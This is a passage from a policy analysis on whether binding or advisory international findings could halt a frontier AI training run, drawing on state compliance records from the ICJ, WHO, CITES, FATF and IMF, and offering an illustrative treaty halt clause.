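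For an AI halt, time may settle the matter anyway, since appointing the South Pacific fisheries panel in 2023 took 37 days.

### Compliance within sixty days

Suppose the United States ignores a trigger finding and another party asks a court for a binding order on day 1. If the court takes 18 days, as the ICJ did in Ukraine's 2022 case against Russia, the order comes on day 19. The table shows when the halt would begin if the United States then complied as quickly as states did in earlier cases.

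| Earlier case | Days from ruling to action | Day the halt would begin |
|---|---|---|
| Ghana releases the *ARA Libertad* | 4 | 23 |
| United States ends its steel tariffs | 24 | 43 |
| Nicaragua pays Costa Rica $378,890.59 (2018) | 34 | 53 |
| Pakistan gives India consular access to Jadhav (2019) | 47 | 66 |
| Russia returns the Ukrainian servicemen | 105 | 124 |
| Libya withdraws its last troops from Chad's Aouzou Strip (1994) | 116 | 135 |
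| Russia returns the Ukrainian naval vessels | 177 | 196 |
| Russia releases the *Arctic Sunrise* | 196 | 215 |
| Nigeria leaves the Bakassi Peninsula | About 1,400 | About 1,420 |

Only the first three response times would stop the run before day 60. Ghana gave up a ship and Nicaragua a small sum of money, neither of which contributed much to their security. The United States gave up something its steel producers valued, but the threatened retaliation would have hurt other American exporters. Pakistan's 47 days would count as prompt in any of the studies of ICJ compliance, but a halt that began on day 66 would come six days after the developer finished the model.

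Powerful states comply least with orders that affect their security. France kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, Russia kept fighting in Ukraine and China kept control of Scarborough Shoal, despite rulings against them. When such states did comply, they usually acted through their own laws or a political deal. Even one of the faster deals, Russia's prisoner exchange with Ukraine, took 105 days.

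## How states have complied with advisory findings

States may lawfully ignore advisory findings, and they often do. Governments carry out roughly a third of UN human rights committees' decisions against them, but nearly every country that an anti-money-laundering body has publicly listed has changed its law. States seem most likely to follow advice when someone other than the adviser penalizes them for ignoring it.

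### Travel advice during epidemics

The WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern when a disease threatens to spread between countries. A committee of experts advises on the decision but does not make it. In July 2022 the Director-General declared an emergency over mpox, although nine of the committee's fifteen members opposed it.

The Director-General then issues temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless renewed. The International Health Regulations define them as "non-binding advice". A government may take stricter measures than the WHO recommends, but Article 43 sets binding limits on them. The measures must rest on scientific evidence and must not restrict travel more than reasonably available alternatives that would protect health equally well. If the government refuses entry to travellers, it must tell the WHO within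 48 hours and give its reasons. A government that closes its border against the WHO's advice may therefore breach the Regulations, even though the advice itself is not binding.

In August 2014 the WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa and advised against general travel bans. Rhymer and Speare (2016), in *Countries’ response to WHO’s travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak*, searched government and travel websites the following spring and emailed embassies where the rules were unclear. They got usable information on 187 of the 196 parties. Of these, 43 barred foreigners who had recently been in a badly affected country, and 15 imposed other substantial restrictions, such as quarantine or a medical certificate. In total, 58 states (31 per cent) exceeded or disregarded the advice. Australia stopped processing visas for people from the affected countries, but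 denied that this was a travel ban.

The other 69 per cent probably make the advice look more effective than it was. Many of those countries received few travellers from West Africa, so they gave up little by following the advice. The survey also recorded only the rules published at one moment, so it would have missed any ban already lifted.

Most of the harm from ignoring the WHO's advice fell on the countries with Ebola. Airlines cut services against that advice, and Liberia's incoming flights fell from 27 a week to 6, according to the journal article *Ebola*. Local officials also made their own rules. Four days before a tropical medicine conference in New Orleans, Louisiana's health department told people who had recently been in the affected countries to stay away (Olliaro, Lasry and Tiffany, *Out of (West) Africa*, 2015).

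Compliance was worse during COVID-19. The WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020 without recommending any travel restrictions, and the United States announced a ban on most foreigners arriving from China the next day. By late February, 38 governments had reported significant restrictions to the WHO. By late April, every destination the UN's tourism agency tracked had travel restrictions. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, 56 countries introduced travel measures within days, while the WHO was advising against blanket bans.

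According to some research, early restrictions slowed the spread of COVID-19, so the governments that ignored the WHO were not necessarily wrong. But they acted in much the same way whether the evidence was good or bad, because each feared being the country that had done too little. A government told to halt its leading AI developer would similarly fear falling behind, and other countries would share the danger if the developer carried on.

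### Decisions on human rights complaints

Eight UN committees can hear complaints from individuals against states that have accepted the procedure. Their decisions, called views, are not binding in themselves. *A Room Full of ‘Views’* (Ullmann and von Staden, 2024) compiles the decisions published from 1979 to 2019 and matches them with information on what states did next. More than 1,400 of them found a violation. States complied with 19 to 39 per cent of these, depending partly on whether partial compliance counts, according to *Compliance with UN treaty body decisions*, written by one of the two researchers for OpenGlobalRights.

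The same article gives compliance rates of 50 to 60 per cent for human rights judgments in the European system and 14 per cent for the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. Both courts' judgments are binding. The Inter-American rate is hard to compare with the others because that court often orders many remedies in one case, and a state must carry out all of them to comply fully.

If a state ignores a committee's findings, the victim usually bears the consequences, though the government may face criticism at home. States comply more often when they have a capable, independent civil service and campaign groups that can operate freely. Uruguay, Namibia and Sierra Leone have some of the best compliance records, along with Switzerland and Finland, so wealth does not fully explain compliance.

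States are least likely to carry out UN treaty bodies' recommendations to pay compensation. The treaty bodies rarely specify an amount, so unwilling governments can dispute how much they owe, and even willing ones are unsure what to pay. Late replies and stalling also weaken the treaty bodies' follow-up, according to OpenGlobalRights' *Improving domestic compliance with UN treaty body decisions*. An AI body that can only advise should therefore specify which training run should stop and by what hour.

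National law sometimes gives legal force to findings that are only advisory internationally. In 2014 a UN committee found that Spain had failed to protect Ángela González Carreño and her daughter, whom the girl's father had killed in 2003. Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to pay González Carreño €600,000 in 2018. Since 1996, a Colombian law has allowed the state to pay compensation recommended by certain international human rights bodies.

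### Wildlife trade suspensions

The Standing Committee of the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) can recommend that all parties stop trading with a country. The grounds include inadequate national laws, missing reports and unsustainable exports, according to CITES. John Scanlon, who led the Convention's secretariat from 2010 to 2018, notes that the other parties are expected to apply these suspensions, although the Convention's text does not oblige them to.

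Importing governments can apply a suspension easily because their customs officers already check export permits and only have to refuse those from the suspended country. The Convention also lets parties adopt stricter rules than its own, which gives a cautious government a legal basis for refusing. The cost falls mainly on the suspended country's exporters, and the importing country can often buy elsewhere.

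According to CITES, the Committee recommended in October 2018 that all parties suspend commercial trade with Comoros and Ecuador over their national laws. The suspension was to take effect after 60 days, giving the two governments a last chance to act.

Some countries change their laws under this pressure. CITES recommended a suspension against Thailand in 1991, and Thailand passed a new wildlife protection law the following year. There seems to be no reliable figure for how often this happens, and the pressure can take years to work. Liberia faced a suspension in January 2016 for failing to put the necessary measures in place, according to Save the Elephants' *CITES committee deploys trade bans, eyes September meet*. In October 2018, CITES still listed it among twenty countries whose laws needed priority attention. The Committee praised four other listed countries (Mauritania, Pakistan,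 Tanzania and Uzbekistan) for substantive progress.

At the same meeting, the Committee also put pressure on a rich country, recommending that Japan take immediate action over its trade in sei whales (IISD 2018). Japan had been bringing home meat from whales it caught on the high seas. It has since moved that hunt to its own waters, where the rule it had broken does not apply.

The Committee now uses its powers more often. At its November 2023 meeting, it considered compliance measures under one article of the Convention for almost 20 countries, up from a handful at earlier meetings, according to TRAFFIC's *How is CITES sharpening its teeth for better compliance*. Scanlon worries that the parties are moving to sanctions too quickly and that doubts about their legal basis will continue. If a large exporter challenged a suspension, the other parties might struggle to explain why they had to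 apply it.

### The Financial Action Task Force's lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has about 40 members, mostly large economies, and sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It has no founding treaty, and its standards are recommendations. Since 2010 it has regularly published two lists of countries that fall short. The "grey list" covers countries that have promised to fix their problems. FATF's *Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) describes them as "actively working with the FATF". FATF calls on its members and urges all other countries to apply stricter checks to countries on the "black list", and in the worst cases countermeasures, as FSC Montserrat's *FATF Public Statement October 2023* (2023) sets out.

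The political scientist Julia Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks give the lists their force. In a talk for the UCLA Burkle Center, she described a process that works roughly like this:

1. The FATF assesses a country's laws and puts it on a public list.
2. Foreign banks treat customers there as riskier, because their own regulators can fine them for poor checks.
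3. Payments become slower and more expensive, and some banks stop serving the country.
4. The country's own banks press the government to change the law.
5. The government changes the law so that the FATF will remove the country from the list.

About 20 countries had strong laws against terrorist financing in 2009, and more than 100 had them roughly six years later. Morse found that almost all listed countries adopted such laws within five years, compared with about a quarter of unlisted ones. Countries that relied heavily on cross-border banking moved fastest. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad joined the campaign for a new law.

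These countries already had a binding duty to act under Security Council resolution 1373 of 2001, so the FATF's record does not isolate the effect of advice. It still shows that a public list can get laws passed where a binding order had produced few adequate ones in eight years.

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, doubt that banks punish listed countries as much as Morse thinks. Morse's estimate that listing cut cross-border bank lending by about 14 per cent relied on ten of 47 listed countries, because data for the others were incomplete. When all 47 are included, the estimated fall is under 3 per cent and could be due to chance. Banks also consult many other lists and pay specialist firms for information about individual customers, so they may learn little from the FATF's lists.

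This criticism weakens Morse's explanation more than her finding that listed countries changed their laws. Governments and their banks may have acted because they expected heavy losses, even if the losses were mostly small. That fear can be enough to make countries comply, but it might not last if a large country defied a listing to find out how much it would actually lose.

When banks do react, the FATF can't fully control what they do. Vanuatu and Nauru lost access to international banking for a time, and some Caribbean countries that once had several international banks now have one. Morse said the FATF had since urged banks to judge risks individually instead of cutting off whole countries. Many banks still see little profit in serving small, risky markets.

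### Court opinions on the Wall and the Chagos Islands

In July 2004 the International Court of Justice advised that the barrier Israel was building in the occupied West Bank breached international law. It said Israel must stop building the barrier there, take down the existing parts and compensate the people it had harmed. The General Assembly demanded compliance by 150 votes to 6. Israel rejected the opinion and kept building, and by 2022 it had finished roughly two-thirds of the planned route.

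Israel did move parts of the barrier, but because of rulings by its own Supreme Court, which had power over the government, rather than the international court's advisory opinion. Nine days before that opinion, the Supreme Court ordered changes to a section north-west of Jerusalem because it harmed Palestinian villagers disproportionately. In 2005 the Supreme Court considered the international opinion and declined to follow its conclusion, but still told the government to reconsider the route around one settlement.

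In February 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain should end its administration of the Chagos Islands as rapidly as possible. Britain had separated the islands from Mauritius before its independence, and had removed the population to make way for an American military base on Diego Garcia. The General Assembly gave Britain six months to leave, but Britain stayed, saying the opinion was only advisory.

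Other institutions did act on the opinion. In January 2021 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea treated Mauritius's sovereignty as settled when it heard a boundary dispute with the Maldives. Later that year the UN's postal agency stopped recognising stamps from the British territory. These decisions made the British position harder to defend, though they did not force Britain out. Negotiations began in 2022, and the two governments signed a treaty on 22 May 2025. Mauritius would get the islands, and Britain would lease back Diego Garcia for 99 years at a cost of at least £120 million a year, according to ABC News' *What to know about the deal by Britain to surrender the Chagos* (2026).

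The treaty has been signed but is not in force (Santos, 2026, *Chagos Islands Deal Review*). The United States first welcomed the deal, but President Trump attacked it in January 2026. Britain's bill to implement the treaty then ran out of time in Parliament. The Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026) links the American reversal to disputes over Greenland and over Britain's refusal to let the base support offensive operations against Iran. In September the British defence secretary said the deal could not go ahead without American support.

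On 4 November the British and Mauritian prime ministers agreed to work on a shared plan by the end of the year, but set no date for ratification, according to The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026). Mauritius has since demanded to join the British–American talks and threatened to go to court if there is no clear plan by December, according to allAfrica's *Port-Louis exige d'être associé aux discussions entre Londres et Washington*. Britain still administers the islands almost eight years after the opinion.

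The opinion changed what Britain was willing to sign, which was more than many lawyers expected in 2019. But it had little effect on the United States, which has the base and stands to lose the most. An advisory finding about an AI model could have the same weakness if a smaller government wanted to comply but relied on American chips or military protection.

### Who could act on advice to halt a training run

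If the AI body in the sixty-day case can only recommend a halt, someone other than the developer and the US government has to act on its advice. The table shows who might do so. Its AI counterparts are inferred from the other regimes and do not currently exist.

| Advice | Who mainly pays if a state ignores it | Who else acts on it | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO travel advice | Countries with the outbreak | Airlines, often against the advice | None that would help a halt |
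| Human rights views | The victim | Campaigners and some national courts | Campaigners and courts that cite the finding |
| CITES suspensions | The target's exporters | Governments that refuse permits | Governments that refuse export licences for chips |
| FATF lists | Banks and their customers in the listed country | Foreign banks | Cloud providers and insurers |
| Court opinions | People living under the disputed policy | Other courts and UN bodies | Courts that treat the finding as evidence |

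Cloud providers could act fastest. If the developer rents its computing power, a contract could let the provider suspend service within hours of a finding. But some of the largest providers also invest in AI developers or train their own models, so they would be less detached than a foreign bank assessing a listed country. National regulators could counter that by fining providers that host a run after a finding, as they fine banks for poor checks.

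Chip suppliers would have less influence over this run, because the developer already has its chips on day 0, but they could threaten its next model by refusing new orders. Governments could also extend Scher and colleagues' proposed chip export controls to any state that ignores a finding. The leading chip designer is American, but much of the manufacturing takes place in Taiwan with Dutch equipment. Using the controls against the United States would therefore require the Taiwanese and Dutch governments to be willing to act against it, which seems unlikely.

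An insurer could refuse to cover harm from a model whose developer kept training after a finding. That would worry lenders, who often want insurance on the projects they finance, though a very rich developer could do without insurance. Governments could also bar the finished model from their markets, which would go one step further than Macron's proposal for the Paris principles. A ban would do little to deter a developer that planned to use the model privately to automate AI research.

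The FATF's success is also harder to repeat against the United States. Listing puts pressure on countries that need foreign banks more than those banks need them, and the FATF has never listed the United States. An AI list would have to work against that country, which has many of the leading AI developers, cloud providers and chip designers.

Timing is also a problem. Even the FATF's best results took up to five years, so a public list would probably do more good before day 0 than after it. An AI body could list the countries that have no law empowering an official to stop a training run, and chip and cloud regulators elsewhere could require extra checks on developers based in the listed countries. To get off the list, a government would have to pass such a law before any model reached a trigger.

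## Whether legal force itself changes what states do

Legal force probably makes states somewhat more likely to keep a promise, but by less than a simple comparison of signatories with non-signatories suggests. Comparing the records of binding rulings and advisory findings can't settle the question, because courts and advisory bodies ask for different things. A court may tell a government to withdraw its troops, while the FATF asks for a new banking law. Governments also choose which duties to accept, and mostly choose ones they expect to fulfil.

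### Promises that states already mean to keep

Governments can comply with a treaty because they negotiated terms that were easy to meet. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) illustrate this with school orchestras in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* A school board member counts the mistakes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 per cent. The counts are about the same, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music.

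The article was a reply to Abram and Antonia Chayes and other scholars, who had found that states usually comply with treaties without much enforcement. These scholars blamed most breaches on vague texts, weak administration or events outside a government's control. Downs and colleagues accepted that states usually comply, but thought this was because the treaties required only modest changes. They define a treaty's *depth of cooperation* roughly as the difference between what it requires and what states would have done without it.

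They illustrate this with two countries that charge each other tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. Each would gain still more by cheating while the other complied, and the only penalty is that the other side goes back to high tariffs. A 5 per cent cut holds if that penalty lasts two periods. Even if it lasts for ever, the deepest cut that holds is about 37 per cent. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but deeper agreements need harsher penalties.

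Halting the leading training run would require a state to depart very far from what it would otherwise do, so good compliance with treaties that require little change is weak evidence that states would respect a halt. Switching off chips also takes little administrative skill, so a lack of administrative capacity could not be an innocent explanation for a breach.

### The dispute over currency restrictions

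The best-studied test of legal commitment comes from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept Article VIII of its founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for imports, interest and other current transactions. Members choose whether to accept, but acceptance is binding and permanent. The IMF gives no direct reward for accepting and rarely punishes a breach, so the case comes close to isolating the effect of the legal promise.

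Simmons (2000) argued in *International Law and State Behavior* that a public legal commitment influences governments through their reputation. Investors and traders prefer countries that keep their word, so breaking such a commitment harms a government more than reversing an ordinary policy. She estimated that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than comparable non-signatories.

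Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data, on up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997, and found that most of the change came before governments signed. The share of countries with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in the four years or so before signing. The IMF usually encouraged governments to sign once they had largely removed their restrictions. On this view, the treaty mainly *screens* for governments that already intend to comply and does little to *constrain* them later.

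She then built a statistical model that allowed for causes nobody can measure directly, such as a government's belief in open markets. Selection accounted for between 31 and 95 per cent of the effect that standard methods would credit to the treaty. The remaining effect was a reduction of 13 points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, and almost nothing after that.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. A government that means to comply when it signs may later be tempted to stop, but it has more to lose by stopping because it made a promise. If a government changes its policy before signing because it plans to sign, that change is arguably also an effect of the treaty. They also found that one of the model's variables predicted signing almost perfectly, which makes the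 estimates unreliable.

Their own method paired signatories with similar countries that had not signed. They started with 66 countries and found good matches for 42 to 47 of them, based on having the same recent record on restrictions and similar economies. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely to restrict payments. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range of about 4 to 43 points, and matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences.

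Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, reanalyzed the data with a model that allows for unmeasured causes but makes less rigid assumptions about them. They concluded that both sides were partly right. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions by about 6 percentage points among countries that signed, and the effect lasted roughly a decade. The reduction would have been about 10 points among countries that did not sign, which suggests that those with the most to change stayed out.

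Six points seems the most credible estimate, a useful but small effect. The effect would probably be smaller for AI, where ignoring a finding might give a government a decisive lead over a rival. A government that restricts payments gains no such lead and annoys investors.

### What 224 studies found

Article VIII is one clause of one treaty. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) tried to cover the whole field in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's impact, then pooled the 82 better ones. One of the researchers told Nautilus that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

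The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and torture, so Poirier and Hoffman needed a common scale. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, they explain that they converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its margin of uncertainty. They then tested which treaty features went with better results. A Z-statistic indicates how confident one can be that an effect exists but not how large it is, so a large study of a tiny effect can score higher than a small study of a big one.

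Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. Enforcement was the only feature within negotiators' control that seemed able to make treaties more effective. York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022) describes enforcement as penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight bodies and transparency rules did not help, according to Global Strategy Lab's page on the study.

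The timing also counts against legal force as the main cause. Hoffman wrote for Democracy Without Borders that ratification had much smaller effects than the earlier stages of treaty-making, and that entry into force had none. If the legal duty itself changed behaviour, one would expect some change when the duty began. Hoffman and colleagues think that successful treaties work mainly by spreading norms among governments during negotiations. Simmons and Hopkins could answer that governments adjust early because they know the duty is coming.

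There are two reasons not to read "mostly failed" too literally. York University also links the Convention on the Rights of the Child to harmful effects, but promising to protect children is unlikely to make a government treat them worse, so selection probably distorts some of the pooled results. The synthesis also compares having a treaty with having none, whereas an AI negotiator needs to know how a binding treaty compares with a non-binding one.

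### Binding and non-binding promises on one problem

The best-known comparison of this kind comes from the North Sea. Conventions signed in Oslo in 1972 and Paris in 1974 bound their parties to control dumping at sea and pollution from land, but for years they produced few demanding limits. In 1987 ministers from the coastal states signed a declaration in London that had no legal force. They promised to cut the flow of nutrients and dangerous substances by about half between 1985 and 1995, and to phase out the burning of waste at sea.

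Jon Birger Skjærseth studied these promises for a 1998 book edited by David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff, and found that the declarations sped up action that the conventions had failed to produce. Burning waste at sea ended in 1991. Most of the states roughly met the phosphorus target but missed the nitrogen target, as much of the nitrogen came from farms. Victor's explanation is that governments unsure of what they can deliver will promise more if the promise is not binding.

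In *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (2006), Skjærseth, Olav Schram Stokke and Jørgen Wettestad thought flexible membership mattered more. The London meeting could leave out parties to the Paris convention with little interest in the North Sea, such as Spain and Portugal. They also found that governments prepare binding rules more thoroughly, which makes behaviour more likely to change, provided that negotiators have not weakened the targets. The North Sea states later turned many of their promises into binding rules, so the case supports starting with non-binding commitments and following them with binding ones.

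On the same day in 1988, governments signed a binding protocol and a non-binding declaration on air pollution from nitrogen oxides. The protocol, signed in Sofia, froze emissions, generally at 1987 levels. Twelve European states also signed the declaration, which committed them to cut emissions by about 30 per cent by 1998. Norway and several others missed that target. A country that cut its emissions by 20 per cent would have missed the declaration's target but still done far more than the protocol required.

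Non-binding commitments can also achieve very little. Four years after the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code on recruiting foreign health workers, most people interviewed in four rich countries reported no significant policy change because of it, according to *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*.

The evidence that non-binding terms attract more states is stronger. In the last hours of the Paris climate talks in 2015, the United States insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in the sentence on rich countries' emission targets. With "shall", the agreement would probably have needed the Senate's consent, which President Obama had little hope of getting. The drawback of this wider membership was that countries set their own targets, and the first round fell well short of the agreement's temperature goals.

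### What a legal duty adds

A treaty can change domestic politics before anyone breaks it. Simmons and Hopkins point out that ratification needs the support of people who want to bind the government, as well as people who like the policy. Those people can then hold the government to its public promise. Legal form also helps a government that wants to act. *The WHO FCTC’s lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes how Uruguay relied heavily on the WHO's tobacco treaty to defend one of its tobacco-control measures before an international tribunal. It also warns that treaty talks are expensive and may fail or produce an unworkable text.

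Experiments suggest that the effect on public opinion has limits. Stephen Chaudoin reported in *Promises or Policies?* (2014) that telling Americans a trade restriction would break an international agreement mainly affected those without strong views on trade, and barely affected the rest. In the sixty-day case, a legal duty might therefore sway undecided voters, but probably not the developer's investors or politicians who fear falling behind China. No experiment appears to have varied only whether an expert body's finding was binding.

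Legal duty also changes what other governments may do. If the United States breaches a binding halt, China can take *countermeasures*, acts that would normally break its own obligations to the United States but are lawful as a response to the breach. It could suspend commitments on investment, for example. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, countermeasures must be proportionate, aim to restore compliance and not involve force. China would normally have to demand compliance and offer to negotiate first, although it could take urgent steps to protect its rights.

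If the finding is only advisory, China could still respond with unfriendly acts that are lawful anyway, such as refusing visas. Whether the finding is binding should matter most to smaller states that rely on trade agreements and would not want to break them. It matters less between the two leading powers, which have restricted each other's trade for years without waiting for a court to find a breach.

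A serious breach of a binding treaty can also let the other parties suspend their own duties under it. If the United States committed such a breach, China could lawfully restart its training runs. That threat might deter the United States from cheating, but carrying it out would end the halt.

### Whether a binding body hesitates

A body may be slower to announce a finding if the announcement forces governments to act. At the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Board of Governors must report a country to the Security Council if it formally finds "non-compliance". In November 2003 the Board deplored Iran's "breaches" of its obligations but avoided the word "non-compliance". It made the formal finding almost two years later, in September 2005. France, Germany and the United Kingdom were negotiating with Iran for most of that time and did not want a referral to spoil the talks.

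The Board moved much faster against North Korea, finding non-compliance on 1 April 1993, less than three weeks after the country announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. So a legal consequence does not always cause delay, especially when the breach is open and nobody sees much to gain by waiting.

During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, U.S. Defense Department officials wrote a paper advising caution about the word "genocide", because a finding could commit the government "to actually 'do something'". Ten years later, government lawyers advised that a finding of genocide in Darfur would create no duty to act. Secretary of State Colin Powell then declared that genocide had taken place there and said that the finding required no new action. The circumstances differed in many ways, but the officials in 1994 themselves linked their hesitation to the duty they expected a finding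 to create.

Advisory bodies also hesitate to issue findings. The Associated Press reported in 2015 that WHO officials had put off declaring an emergency over Ebola partly because the affected countries might see it as a hostile act. Officials seem to worry about what will follow a finding even when its only legal result is advice, and legal force adds one more consequence.

Some hesitation would be useful in an AI body, since a mistaken halt is expensive and a second round of tests might catch the error. But the delay would have to last days rather than years.

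### Two leading states

Suppose the United States and China are considering a treaty under which both would halt after a finding. Three invented probabilities describe each design:

- *J* is the chance that both join. If either stays out, neither halts.
- *F* is the chance that the body makes the finding in time.
- *C* is the chance that each state complies, independently of the other.

The binding design has *J* = 0.4, *F* = 0.7 and *C* = 0.85, and the advisory design has *J* = 0.9, *F* = 0.9 and *C* = 0.45. These values assume that binding terms deter states and make the body hesitate, but improve compliance. The expected share of the two states that halt is *JFC*, and the chance that both halt is *JFC*². The table also varies *J* for the binding design.

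| Design | *J* | Expected share that halts | Chance that both halt | Chance that only one halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Binding | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Binding, harder to join | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Binding, easier to join | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

With the original values, the advisory design stops more training on average, but the binding design is more likely to stop both states. The advisory design is better if the aim is to slow the field or reduce the number of dangerous models, because each halt helps. But if one finished model is enough to cause the harm, stopping only one state is of little use, so the binding design is better. The advisory design also has a 40 per cent chance of leaving one state idle while its rival continues, an outcome both governments would dread.

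As joining becomes easier and *J* passes about 0.32, the binding design becomes more likely than the advisory one to stop both states. Above about 0.61, it leads on both measures. But *C* is unlikely to stay fixed as *J* rises, because the governments that join last are usually the least willing to comply. At a *J* of 0.7, the binding design is more likely to stop both states only if *C* is above about 0.58.

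The assumption that the two states act independently matters even more. Each might halt only if it sees the other halt. If *r* is the correlation between their decisions, running from 0 for independence to 1 when they always do the same thing, the chance that both halt becomes:

*JF*[*C*² + *rC*(1 − *C*)]

With the original values, the advisory design overtakes the binding one on this measure too once the correlation *r* passes about 0.23. At an *r* of 1, it leads by 0.36 to 0.24. The correlation could be negative if one state is tempted to race ahead when the other halts, and the binding design's lead would then grow. Inspectors who could quickly confirm that both countries' chips had stopped would probably raise the correlation, because neither government would have to take the other's halt on trust.

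## A halt clause worked through

The clause below is an illustration and does not come from any existing or proposed treaty. It assumes an AI treaty with a Board of technical experts, a Council in which every party has one vote, and a standing Review Panel. A "Party concerned" is any party with jurisdiction over the developer or the chips in use.

1. "The Board may find, by a two-thirds vote, that a model has reached a trigger listed in Annex A. The written finding shall name the developer, the training run, the trigger and the tests." This sets the form of a valid finding.
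2. "Within 48 hours of the finding, each Party concerned shall order the developer to stop the run within a further 24 hours, and shall take all measures necessary to enforce the order. The order shall forbid any use of the model's saved weights except for testing." This creates the duty to halt and keeps the unfinished model out of use.
3. "The halt lapses 30 days after the finding unless the Council confirms it by a two-thirds vote in which Parties concerned take no part. A confirmed halt lasts a further 90 days, and the Council may renew it." This lets experts act at once but leaves a long halt to governments.
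4. "Within ten days of the finding, a Party concerned may object that it discriminates against that Party's developers or relies on a capability outside Annex A. The Review Panel shall rule within 15 days, and the halt continues in the meantime." This permits a narrow objection without lifting the halt.
5. "This Agreement enters into force for a State only after the State has adopted a law empowering an official to carry out paragraph 2 and has held a practice halt. Each Party shall hold a practice halt every year." This puts national power in place before any finding.
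6. "The Board shall send the developer its test results at least 24 hours before a finding and consider any reply. The developer may ask the Review Panel to lift the halt. The Panel shall rule within 15 days, and the halt continues in the meantime." This gives the developer notice and an independent review.
7. "If a Party concerned does not carry out paragraph 2, the other Parties shall stop supplying it with AI chips and shall bar the model from their markets." This attaches a fixed cost to refusal.
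8. "A Party may withdraw on twelve months' notice but may not suspend this Agreement. Withdrawal does not release a training run that a finding already covers." This stops a government from leaving in order to finish a run.

The ban on using the saved weights matters because the finding is that the model can already automate AI research. Without the ban, the developer could stop training on day 3 and use the unfinished model to develop its successor.

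Drug control provides a precedent for paragraphs 1 and 4. Under the *1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances*, the World Health Organization's assessments of a drug are "determinative as to medical and scientific matters". A commission of governments then decides whether to control the drug, and may take economic, social and legal factors into account. A government that cannot apply all the controls must give its reasons within 180 days, and must still apply a minimum, including licences and criminal penalties. It can also request a review, during which the decision generally stays in effect. Because the decision takes 180 days to become fully effective, the model clause instead imposes the halt first and lets governments vote afterwards.

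A one-day hearing is short but possible. On 26 November 2023, during the Greenpeace protest, the Secretary-General of the International Seabed Authority (ISA) asked Greenpeace for comments. He received them the next day and issued his temporary measures that same day (*The Secretary-General of the ISA takes immediate measures*, 2023). With AI, however, a day's warning gives a developer time to copy its weights to a country outside the treaty.

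### The sixty-day run under the clause

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| −1 | The Board sends the developer its test results and considers its reply |
| 0 | The Board makes the finding, with 60 days of training left |
| 2 | The United States orders the developer to stop |
| 3 | The run stops, with 57 days of training left |
| 5 | The developer asks the Review Panel to lift the halt |
| 10 | The United States objects, on the last day allowed |
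| 20 | The Panel rules on the developer's request |
| 25 | The Panel rules on the American objection |
| 30 | The Council confirms the halt, or the halt lapses |
| 120 | A confirmed halt ends unless the Council renews it |

If the developer wins on day 20, it resumes from its saved weights and finishes on day 77, which is 17 days late. If the halt lapses on day 30, the developer finishes on day 87. If the Council confirms the halt once and does not renew it, the developer finishes on day 177.

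### Three ways the clause could fail

Suppose the President wants to stop the run but has no legal power to order it. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a proposal that makes states responsible for pausing model development, but that duty is of little use if a government lacks the power to carry it out. Paragraph 5 should prevent this problem, because the United States could not have joined without a halt law. The yearly practice would also expose smaller faults, such as an American deadline of 72 hours where the treaty allows 48. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) similarly proposes requiring states to develop and test infrastructure for swiftly halting AI development.

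But Congress could repeal the law between two practice halts, or the parties could add a trigger that the law doesn't cover. Paragraph 2 then fails, the developer finishes on day 60, and paragraph 7 punishes a government that wanted to comply. That is harsh, though the threat of losing chip supplies might help the President persuade Congress to act. Paragraph 5 also has a drawback, because if Congress never passes a halt law, the United States never becomes a party and the treaty doesn't oblige it to stop the run.

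If the United States has the power but objects to the finding, paragraph 4 keeps the run paused while the Panel considers the objection. Giving notice of withdrawal on day 10 would not help either, because the United States would stay bound for another year. Even six months' notice would outlast the run, and that is the period in START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty that Finke considers perhaps the closest precedent for an AI agreement.

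Paragraph 8 matters more if the United States gave notice long before the finding and its withdrawal takes effect on, say, day 15, because the halt would still bind the United States after it leaves. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention allows this, since it releases a departing state from future duties unless the treaty provides otherwise. The Energy Charter Treaty, for example, protects existing investments for twenty years after a state leaves.

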